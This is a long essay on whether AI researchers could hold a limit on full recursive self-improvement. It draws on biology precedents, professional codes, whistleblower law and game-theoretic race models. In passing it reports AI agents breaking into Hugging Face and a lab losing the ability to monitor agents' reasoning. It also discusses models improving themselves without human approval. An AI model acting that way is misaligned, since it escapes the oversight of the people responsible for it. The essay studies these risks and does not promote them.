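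From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused its funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research. It exempted some projects during the pause and afterwards returned to reviewing proposals one at a time.

On 5 May 2025 the White House took a stricter approach with *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order against "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order allowed 120 days for a new policy to replace the existing rules, but officials took more than fourteen months, and the suspension stayed in place in the meantime.

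The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. These outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment. Scientists must state in writing whether a project qualifies. If work turns out to be forbidden, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

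This sanction is strong for a university laboratory, but it affects only those who need federal money. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take a new law. The policy exempts purely computational research in most cases, even when scientists use software to design new microbes. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government would monitor AI in biology without banning its use in hazardous projects.

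The policy creates a review body outside the individual agencies, but the funding agencies set it up and it can only make recommendations. Reason (2025) had pointed out that public oversight outside the department that funds the research would need an act of Congress. An expert quoted in Infection Control Today (2026) doubted that there was a gap for another committee to fill.

### The 14-day limit on growing human embryos

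In 1984 a British government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a ban on growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks the future axis of the body. After it forms, the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee could have chosen an earlier or later stage, but a limit set in days is one that anyone can count.

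Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990. A licensing authority oversees the laboratories, and a researcher who keeps an embryo past the limit can go to prison for up to ten years. About a dozen countries adopted the same limit in law, and others put it in guidelines.

Nobody is known to have broken the 14-day rule on human embryo research, but for a quarter of a century nobody could have, because embryos died in the dish after little more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, then ended the experiments to respect the limit. No American federal law required the New York team to stop.

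Once the limit began to hold back research, scientists pressed to change it. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growing embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work. It called for public discussion and said that specialised committees could consider individual proposals if they had public support and the law allowed them. British law did not change, though in late 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended an extension to 28 days, which only Parliament could grant. In 2023 several laboratories used stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that closely resembled embryos of about 14 days. Most laws on embryos did not clearly cover these structures.

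The United States instead withheld government funding for embryo research. An ethics board had endorsed some research on fertilisation outside the body in 1979, also with a limit of 14 days, but Cook-Deegan recounts that the health secretary never accepted its recommendations. Unlike a licensing requirement, a ban on grants can't restrict privately funded work, so research continued in private clinics. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that, by withholding funding, officials had lost their most direct means of influencing the research.

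### Genome editing and He Jiankui

Cook-Deegan found that by 1997, every country that had explicitly addressed inherited changes to human DNA had restricted them. Germany made them a crime, and the NIH committee said it would not "at present" consider proposals. He warned that restrictions worded too early could cover harmless cases. For example, some women carry diseased mitochondria, the structures that power a cell, and a doctor could move the nucleus of such a woman's egg into a healthy donor egg. This changes what her daughters pass on, but hardly anyone who opposed gene splicing had it in mind. Britain legalised a form of this treatment in 2015.

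CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of gene editing, made the question of whether to edit human embryos urgent. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and the public broadly agreed. Nobody had the power to enforce this conditional moratorium. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies wrote that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight, and critics later argued that this had made it less clear what was forbidden.

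In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Chinese rules from 2003 already prohibited the procedure but carried no serious penalty. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. The court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime in its own right.

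Nearly everyone in the field agreed with the limit, but several scientists in the United States knew about his plans or the pregnancy and none of them told the public.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years on creating gene-edited children, during which governments would agree on terms for any exceptions. Governments reached no such worldwide agreement. Almost everyone still condemns He Jiankui's experiment, and nobody has publicly announced repeating it. But in 2025 the American company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, so the reward for going first may be growing.

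### Mirror bacteria

In all known life, proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. They judged that nobody could build one for at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to fund the work, unless compelling evidence showed there was no such danger.

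Some of the signatories had a stake in the work. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The group did not object to making individual mirror molecules, so chemists can still do plenty of research that stops well short of a living cell. These molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

The limit has since become partly official. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so no federal grant may pay for it. Under that policy, a private laboratory could still legally try. Nobody has broken the limit because nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, much as nobody was able to break the 14-day rule in 1990.

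### Conditions that helped a limit to hold

The table lists five conditions that might explain these results. It treats the two fission attempts separately because one failed and the other succeeded.

| Limit | Line easy to see? | Few people able to cross it? | Control over funds, licences or publication? | Commercial value at the time | Other work available? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
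| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No | Hope of nuclear power | Experiments could continue | Failed within weeks |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | Mostly | Yes | Yes, through journals | Small beside the war | Experiments could continue | Held |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fairly | Yes | NIH grants | Small | Many other DNA experiments | Held for seven months |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | Fairly | Yes | Partly | Small | Other flu research | Held for a year |
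| 14-day embryo limit | Yes | Yes, until recently | Licences in some countries | Small | Younger embryos, animal embryos | Held; guidelines relaxed in 2021 |
| Heritable editing | Yes | No | Partly | Uncertain | Editing cells that are not inherited | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes | Federal grants since 2026 | Small | Mirror molecules | Not yet tested |

The limits of 1939 and 2018 both failed even though anyone could tell whether a paper had appeared or whether a woman was carrying an edited embryo. The 1939 limit also failed despite the small number of people involved. The attempts of 1939 and 1940 suggest that a checkpoint matters a great deal, though the fall of France may have mattered more. The seven cases in the table are too few to separate the effects of the five conditions. The purely voluntary pauses in biology were short, while the 14-day rule, which has the force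 of law in several countries, has lasted much longer.

AI research has some of these conditions. A limit on full recursive self-improvement can be fairly clear if it requires a named person to authorise every change to the training code. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold showed that a limit on the pace of progress cannot be that clear. Few companies have enough chips to train the most capable models, but those companies employ thousands of researchers. The 39 flu researchers included the leaders of both teams whose work had caused the alarm. By contrast, less than a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI, and that was the highest share at any company.

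Governments have little control over the funding of frontier developers, which comes from investment and sales, so no agency can penalise them through their funding as NIH did Cline. The American gain-of-function policy would not apply to them even if it covered AI. The nearest substitute would be control over licences or chips, which governments would have to create or extend for this purpose.

The commercial pressure on AI research is far greater than in any of the six precedents. In 1974 there was almost no biotechnology industry to resist a pause. Stanford University asked about patents on recombinant DNA only after the moratorium, shortly after the guidelines came out in June 1976, according to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). AI companies would have to stop their research while customers were already paying for the results.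 Cook-Deegan wrote that researchers would probably have breached the DNA guidelines more often if they had been more burdensome or scientifically suspect, because the rewards of the race were so large.

AI researchers can turn to other work, such as using AI to design drugs or improving models under human direction. The weakened bacteria of 1975 made the feared accident less likely, but AI-assisted research also brings the next, more capable model closer. Because this substitute work leads towards the forbidden step, it will relieve the pressure to take that step only briefly.

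### Doubts about Asilomar as a model

AI researchers have cited Asilomar more often than any other precedent, and the Future of Life Institute held its 2017 conference on AI principles at the same site. Historians have been more critical of it. In her 1994 book *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright argued that the organisers of the 1975 meeting reduced a broad political question to the technical one of how to contain microbes. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. She also attributed the later loosening of the rules to pressure from scientists and industry as well as to better evidence.

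Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, objected in 2015 to the lesson scientists drew from the Asilomar meeting, which was that experts first notice and define a danger, and the public and the law react afterwards. In Hurlbut's view, Asilomar succeeded mainly at keeping control in scientists' hands. A defender could answer that the biologists stopped without any legislature telling them to, and that the guidelines protected people while the danger was unknown. Both views can be right, because a group can restrain itself sincerely and also gain from writing its own rules.

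The criticism is stronger against AI companies, which have much more to gain from deciding what counts as dangerous. Berg himself doubted that the method would still work. In 2008 he wrote in *Nature* that most researchers in the 1970s had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, while many later worked for companies that put commercial considerations first.

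## How professional norms and working conditions can make researchers keep a limit

Unlike the biologists of 1974, the AI researchers who might one day attempt full RSI are employed by companies that pay them, partly in shares, to make models more capable. Whether they keep a limit will depend largely on what their colleagues think of it and what happens to someone who refuses to break it.

Most proposals for influencing AI researchers rely on outside pressure, such as laws and institutional policies that require, forbid, reward or penalise certain designs. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, calls these extrinsic measures. They are generally designed on the assumption that researchers would rather not comply, so someone has to catch and punish offenders. Baum argues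 that intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to comply, are at least as important, because researchers' reaction to a rule can determine whether it works.

He points out that dog owners generally obey laws to clean up after their dogs, although officials rarely enforce these laws. A ban can also backfire. Some people believe a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning, because it would become a protest against censorship.

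Researchers might resist a limit on AI research if it were presented as a way to keep reckless engineers under control. People who share Jeremy Howard's wish to open up recursive self-improvement to everyone might break a heavy-handed ban in public. The same ban might meet less resistance if it were presented as a professional safety rule, which good engineers follow because they know what can go wrong.

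Incentives can also weaken the will to comply. When day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Presumably they had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt they could pay for it instead. A small fine for breaking a research limit might likewise lead people to treat a violation as an expense rather than a wrong. California's law on frontier AI sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, and a frontier developer could easily afford that. Baum notes that for the worst outcomes, perhaps no penalty could make up for the damage, and there might be nobody left to impose it.

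A rule can also give people an excuse to do what they already want. In the American South, a gentleman who declined a duel looked like a coward, even where duelling was illegal. Some states then barred duellists from public office. On one account, this worked better than ordinary punishment because a man could say he was refusing out of a duty to remain eligible for office. An uneasy researcher could likewise refuse work by citing a limit, without accusing the boss of recklessness.

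Hardly anyone had studied how to influence AI researchers when Baum wrote, so he drew on subjects such as environmental protection. His argument is plausible but has little direct evidence.

### How a limit becomes a habit

Political scientists who study how states accept new rules of conduct describe three stages. A few committed people persuade others, adoption speeds up as states copy one another, and finally the rule becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone discusses it. Women's suffrage took this course. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and by about 1930 twenty countries had given women the vote. Another 48 or so followed in the next twenty years. Adoption rarely speeds up before about a third of states have joined, though nobody can predict exactly when it will.

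Among AI researchers, a limit would have to start with people whose technical work the others respect. Researchers would be more likely to accept a rule that no model may edit its successor's tests if it came from an engineer who runs training than from a campaigner who has never trained a model. The proposers also need somewhere to organise, such as a professional society or a regular workshop. At first they depend on persuasion, since nobody loses standing by ignoring them.

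Once enough colleagues have adopted the limit, even researchers who never found the argument for it convincing go along, because they want to belong or don't want to explain at a job interview why they did something that others refuse to do. Institutions write the limit down, which settles what counts as a breach and who has to respond. They may also do this earlier, which helps the limit spread. Eventually newcomers learn the limit as part of the job, as young biologists learn which microbes need which level of containment, and they don't think to question it.

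Who adopts a limit matters as much as how many do. About 60 states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997. Britain and France, which both made mines, backed it in the middle of that year, and more than 120 states had signed the treaty by the end of the year, although the United States refused. For full recursive self-improvement, the critical parties are the few companies with enough chips to attempt it, and they could continue at the same pace even if every university adopted the norm.

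Self-improving AI is also hard to campaign against. New norms spread most easily when a practice harms innocent people in a few obvious steps, as a landmine does. An unsupervised training run could harm people only through a long series of steps, and experts disagree about nearly every one.

### One reluctant colleague

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model helps explain why some norms spread and others stall. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

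Suppose ten researchers are deciding whether to refuse to work on full RSI. One would refuse alone, another would refuse after one colleague had, another after two, and so on up to the last, who would wait for all nine others. Each refusal leads to the next until all ten refuse. But if the researcher who was waiting for three colleagues waits for four instead, only three people refuse. Nobody else is willing to join after only three refusals, so the other seven carry on working.

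The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A survey would find nearly the same attitudes in both teams, even though everyone in one team refuses and most people in the other carry on. This is another reason the interviews and the July 2026 letter cannot show how researchers would behave if a limit came into force.

An equally small change can restart the process. If the stalled team hires one more person who would refuse even if nobody else did, the number of refusals reaches four and everyone else follows. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and confirmed that small differences in membership can keep a group from acting despite a strong interest in the outcome. They also found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to such differences. In the stalled team, if one of the remaining seven refused on impulse, the number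 would reach four.

The model assumes that people can see what their colleagues do. A researcher who quietly asks for a transfer has no effect on anyone else's decision. The 267 anonymous signatures on the July letter added to its total, but a hesitant engineer couldn't tell from them which colleagues had signed.

### Codes and oaths

Many professions write their norms into a code. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, requires every member to commit to ethical conduct. Its code is intended as a basis for making decisions rather than an algorithm for solving ethical problems.

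McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's influence on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, most taken from questions programmers had posted online, and chose between two courses of action or answered that they were unsure.

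The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an inspection. By the paper's counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to write software that would evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

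The participants only stated what they would do, and with about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Several earlier experiments in other occupations found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, but others found no effect. Even so, a new paragraph in a professional code can't be relied on to stop a dangerous training run.

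A real example may have more influence. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had chosen to write the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who didn't mention it. This doesn't prove that knowing the story changed anyone's mind, since students who follow such news may be more careful people. But it suggests that a course for new AI researchers should spend its time on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and on which engineer could have stopped them, instead of on general principles.

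An oath adds a public promise and can add a penalty. Everyone who works at a bank in the Netherlands has had to take one since 2015. A disciplinary tribunal can fine people who break it or bar them from the industry for up to three years. AI researchers might swear never to start a training run that no person supervises. Colleagues could tell whether someone had broken that oath, which they couldn't with a promise to benefit humanity. But without a tribunal, the only penalty would be embarrassment, and the people most likely to break the oath would probably never take it.

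### Conferences, grants and licences

AI conferences have a weaker version of the power that the main American physics journal had in 1940, because doctoral students need conference papers to get good jobs. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its effects on society, and a year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. A conference could go further and reject work that had crossed a research limit.

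There was little sign of this in 2026. Field and colleagues note that ICML, another leading conference, was hosting a workshop on AI with recursive self-improvement. Such a workshop can discuss dangers as well as methods, but conferences do not hold workshops on subjects their members consider taboo. Publication rules also do not cover the most important work, because companies do not publish their best methods.

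Grant conditions have a similar weakness, because frontier developers don't need grants. Most academics would probably comply if a public agency withheld money or computing time from university groups that let AI run their research unsupervised. Investors and cloud providers could impose conditions on frontier developers, but they too profit from faster progress.

A licence would bind company researchers wherever they worked. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise anywhere, whereas a researcher who leaves one AI company after a scandal can join another. But when American engineering boards introduced a licensing examination for software engineers in 2013, only 81 candidates took it, because hardly any employer asked for the licence. The boards dropped the examination in 2019.

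A licence for AI researchers would need a law that made it compulsory and a definition of the forbidden step clear enough for a disciplinary panel to apply. Licensing thousands of people would be slow, and established researchers could use the requirements to keep out newcomers. Licensing only the few who approve large training runs would be simpler. Anyone who approved a forbidden run would risk their career, so most would find it easier to refuse a manager who pressed them to do it.

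### A right to refuse

Under the 1990 British act that set the 14-day limit on embryo research, nobody with a conscientious objection has a duty to take part in any activity the act governs. An embryologist can therefore decline legal work without having to show that it is dangerous.

An AI researcher's employment contract could contain a similar clause. It would need to specify the work the researcher may refuse, such as any training run in which a model chooses its successor's training data and no person reviews the choice. It would also need to protect the researcher's pay, shares and prospects for some time after a refusal, because a manager can punish the researcher months later by passing them over for promotion.

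Some American employees already have a limited right to refuse work. California bars companies from retaliating against an employee who refuses to do something illegal. New York's law also protects an employee who refuses to take part in activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, though it is unclear whether a court would consider unsupervised AI research such a danger.

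If only one researcher uses a right to refuse work, the employer can give the task to someone else, but the work becomes hard to do at all if most researchers refuse. In Italy, the law lets doctors refuse to perform abortions. More than 60% of gynaecologists refuse, and women in some regions have to travel to find one who will perform the procedure. AI researchers would need to refuse in similar numbers to have a similar effect, so a clause giving them this right would be most useful where a norm against the work had already spread.

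### Protection for people who report a breach

McNamara and colleagues recount that engineers at Volkswagen raised objections to the cheating software with their managers but did not go to the authorities. By 2017 the scandal had cost the company about $30 billion. A limit on AI research would also depend on insiders, since outsiders can see very little of what happens before a model's release.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An employee who reports a breach of a limit on self-improvement may likewise have no legal protection if the limit is only a norm.

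California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, partly solved this when it took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, and large frontier developers to give those employees an anonymous way to report dangers. According to Mondaq, once an employee shows a violation, the company has to prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did.

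But the act leaves out many of the people who might notice a breach. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but an engineer who writes training code might not, even though that engineer could be the first to learn that a model was about to build its successor unsupervised.

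Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the act also protects safety warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. But the act protects people who report violations of the act itself, and it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company wrote a limit on RSI into its framework, its safety staff could therefore legally report a breach of that limit without having to show so large a danger.

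New York was one of the few places where private employees could report a serious danger that broke no law. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the act, so it helps only when the act forbids the conduct they report.

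Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees across the United States who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, note that this standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

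Even a good law may not reassure researchers who watch colleagues lose their jobs. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He suspected that the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

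OpenAI denied this. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company wrote that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. It added that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

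Neither outsiders nor most of OpenAI's staff can tell which account is right. Wang warned that her former colleagues would conclude they could be next. In the threshold model, fear raises the number of colleagues people want with them before they speak up. If every threshold in the ten-person team rose by one, the researcher who would have acted alone would wait for somebody else, so nobody would start.

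SB 53 might not have protected the three even if their account is accurate. It covers disclosures to California's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with authority to act, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts could list what employees may tell an assessor without asking permission, so that nobody has to guess whether cooperating would breach confidentiality.

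### Why researchers might carry on anyway

Employees who hold shares in their company can lose money by objecting to its work. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few people would take that risk. Employees who resign usually lose any shares that have not yet vested, and all employees can expect their shares to fall in value if the company stops a profitable line of research. A contract could let shares go on vesting for someone who moves away from forbidden work. It could do much less about the fall in value, so even a researcher who does no forbidden work has a reason to hope that colleagues will continue it.

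Curiosity may be a harder motive to address than money. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, describes people who want to develop AI for intellectual reasons, which he considers a traditional norm of computer science. Someone who has wondered for ten years how machines learn will not easily give up the most interesting experiment. A limit is easier to accept if researchers can still work on other hard problems, such as how a person can check a proof that is too long to read. Baum proposes changing the norm so that researchers admire work for its benefit to society as well as its cleverness.

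Some researchers, like the Anthropic colleagues Coxon described, also believe that someone will build self-improving AI even if they refuse to. This belief can be self-fulfilling. If ten researchers would all prefer to stop together, but each expects the other nine to carry on, all ten will carry on. A public count of how many would stop if the others did could correct their expectations. It would not help if a rival laboratory really were a few months behind and determined to continue, because refusing would then delay the work by only those few months.

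Researchers also can't refuse to take part in a project they don't know about, and companies keep some projects secret even from their own staff. Thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to enrich uranium during the Second World War without knowing it was for a bomb. An engineer who improves a tool for scheduling experiments may not know that another team has connected it to a model that chooses the experiments. Companies could tell everyone who works on a model how they intend to use it in research, though they would worry about leaks.

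Even without secrecy, people may not notice that a line is being crossed if each of them does only a small part of the work. One engineer writes a program that generates training tasks. Another automates the tests, and a third lets the model start its own runs. A manager then removes an approval step that had become a formality. Each change looks like routine engineering, but together they let the model improve itself without human approval. McNamara and colleagues cite a study by Harrington, which found that codes of conduct did little to stop employees from misusing computers, while a tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. A norm against taking part in full RSI would need to cover anyone who knowingly supplies a part, and one named person would have to answer for the whole system.

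### Refusal when AI can do the work

Researchers have had great power when nearly all of them acted together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within days. The board could not run the company without them, though they were not defending a research limit and many had shares to protect.

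If employees at one company refuse to do certain work, it may only move elsewhere. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the American military. Google let the contract expire, and other companies took over the work.

Researchers' threat to leave becomes weaker as AI does more of their work. Suppose that a company's 1,000 researchers contribute equally and 100 of them refuse to work on its next self-improving system. The project loses 10% of its labour if people do all the work, but only 2% if AI already does 80% of it, and the company can make up that 2% by running more agents. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case replacing the people who refuse could even save money.

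This calculation assumes that AI can do whatever the missing people did. In 2026 it could not, since people still chose most of the research questions. If a company relies on twenty people with unusually good judgement to choose its experiments, and five stop, it can run only three quarters as many well-chosen experiments, however many agents it has. Partial automation can therefore give a few people more power to slow the work than any single researcher had before. It also gives the company a strong reason to automate their judgement next. A professor in Field's study predicted that once AI could run complete research cycles, people would be the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

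Under full recursive self-improvement, humans would do no research, so researchers could not stop the process by withholding their work. A refusal could still stop it if the law reserved some step for people, such as an engineer signing an authorisation, and the company could not find someone else to do it. Requiring a professional licence for that step would help, because any replacement would also risk losing their licence by signing.

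A refusal also gives outsiders information. Coxon's resignation, for example, prompted Hubinger to reply publicly about Anthropic's missing plan, which outsiders might otherwise not have heard about from someone in his position. Automation does not make such statements less valuable, but it leaves fewer researchers to make them, and so fewer people who could report that a laboratory had crossed a line.

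## Why a limit that most people accept can still be broken

Even if most AI researchers agreed that nobody should attempt full recursive self-improvement, somebody might still do it. One group among many might misjudge the danger and go ahead alone. Competing groups might each give up a little safety to stay ahead. Two groups that would both prefer to stop might carry on because neither trusts the other. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

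### One group is enough

Suppose that *n* groups are able to cross a limit, and that each has an independent probability *p* of doing so. The chance that at least one of them crosses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, the chance that at least one group crosses the limit is about 40% with ten groups and 92% with fifty. To keep that chance at 10% with fifty groups, *p* could be no more than about 0.2%. The formula overstates the danger if the groups tend to make the same decision, for example because they all study the same evidence. Even so, near-universal support for a limit is weak protection when many groups can break it.

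Well-meaning and careful groups can still break a limit, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, every group wants only the common good and takes a step only if it thinks the step will do more good than harm. The groups' estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. Because any group can act alone, the step is taken if even the most optimistic group favors it, much as the bidder who most overrates a painting wins the auction and pays too much. Suppose a step would do one unit of harm and the typical error is also one unit. A single group will wrongly judge the step beneficial about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about half.

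Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse and suggest three remedies. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning, although people often still disagree after long discussion. Each group can also consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If every other group has considered the same experiment and declined, they may have noticed something it missed. In one example, a group that is the only one able to act should do so whenever it expects any benefit, but each of four groups should act only if it expects a benefit of at least one unit. Finally, a group can keep its opinion and still defer to the law or a majority vote. The biologists who paused DNA research in 1974 did something similar when they waited for a joint decision.

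The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse is worst when groups act on their own impressions without asking why others hold back. Its formulas allow a comparison of remedies when fifteen groups consider a harmful step and each group's impression has a 75% chance of being right. If every group follows its own impression, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 99%. That chance falls to about 43% if each group makes the best possible allowance for the others' reluctance, and to about 2% if they vote and keep to the result.

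A vote works far better than relying on each group's own good sense, but the result depends on who may vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that if only those able to take the step can vote, the groups that thought it wrong and never developed the ability have no say. Under that rule, the voters on full RSI would be a handful of companies that had all spent billions getting close to it.

Bostrom and his co-authors also raise an objection to their own advice, which is that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply in part that people may be more likely to remember the lone actors who were right than those who were wrong. A norm for AI research can also treat two kinds of defiance differently, by requiring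 researchers to defer to others before crossing a limit but leaving them free to report a crossing on their own.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition can make even a group that judges the danger correctly cross a limit. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses only how much safety to apply, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

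A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*) or 1, whichever is smaller. When *μ* and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero with two teams, but only to 60% with five.

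Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, which in a close race is almost none. When teams know only their own, the weaker ones take bigger risks. More teams generally mean more danger, but if capability matters enough and teams know only their own, adding teams makes the race safer because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

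In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice always earned a player more in the current round, whatever the other player did, but it carried a risk that built up over the whole race. Two players who were always safe could expect a total of 59, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the accumulated risk. Once that risk exceeded about 13%, both would have done better to be safe throughout, although the unsafe choice still looked better in every round.

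### When trust is enough

Two companies that understand the danger equally well may still fail to stop. The tables below show the results when companies A and B each decide whether to start full RSI. In each cell, the first number is A's result and the second is B's. The numbers come from Conitzer's game, in which each company gains 1 from its own RSI and any run causes expected damage of *r* to both.

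In this version, crossing always pays:

| | B crosses | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A crosses | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| A holds back | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

In this one, each company prefers restraint if the other restrains itself:

| | B crosses | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A crosses | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| A holds back | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, A and B each do 0.25 better by crossing the limit, whatever the other does. Both therefore cross and lose 0.5 each, although they would have had 0 if both had held back. Assurance doesn't help, because a company gains by crossing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back.

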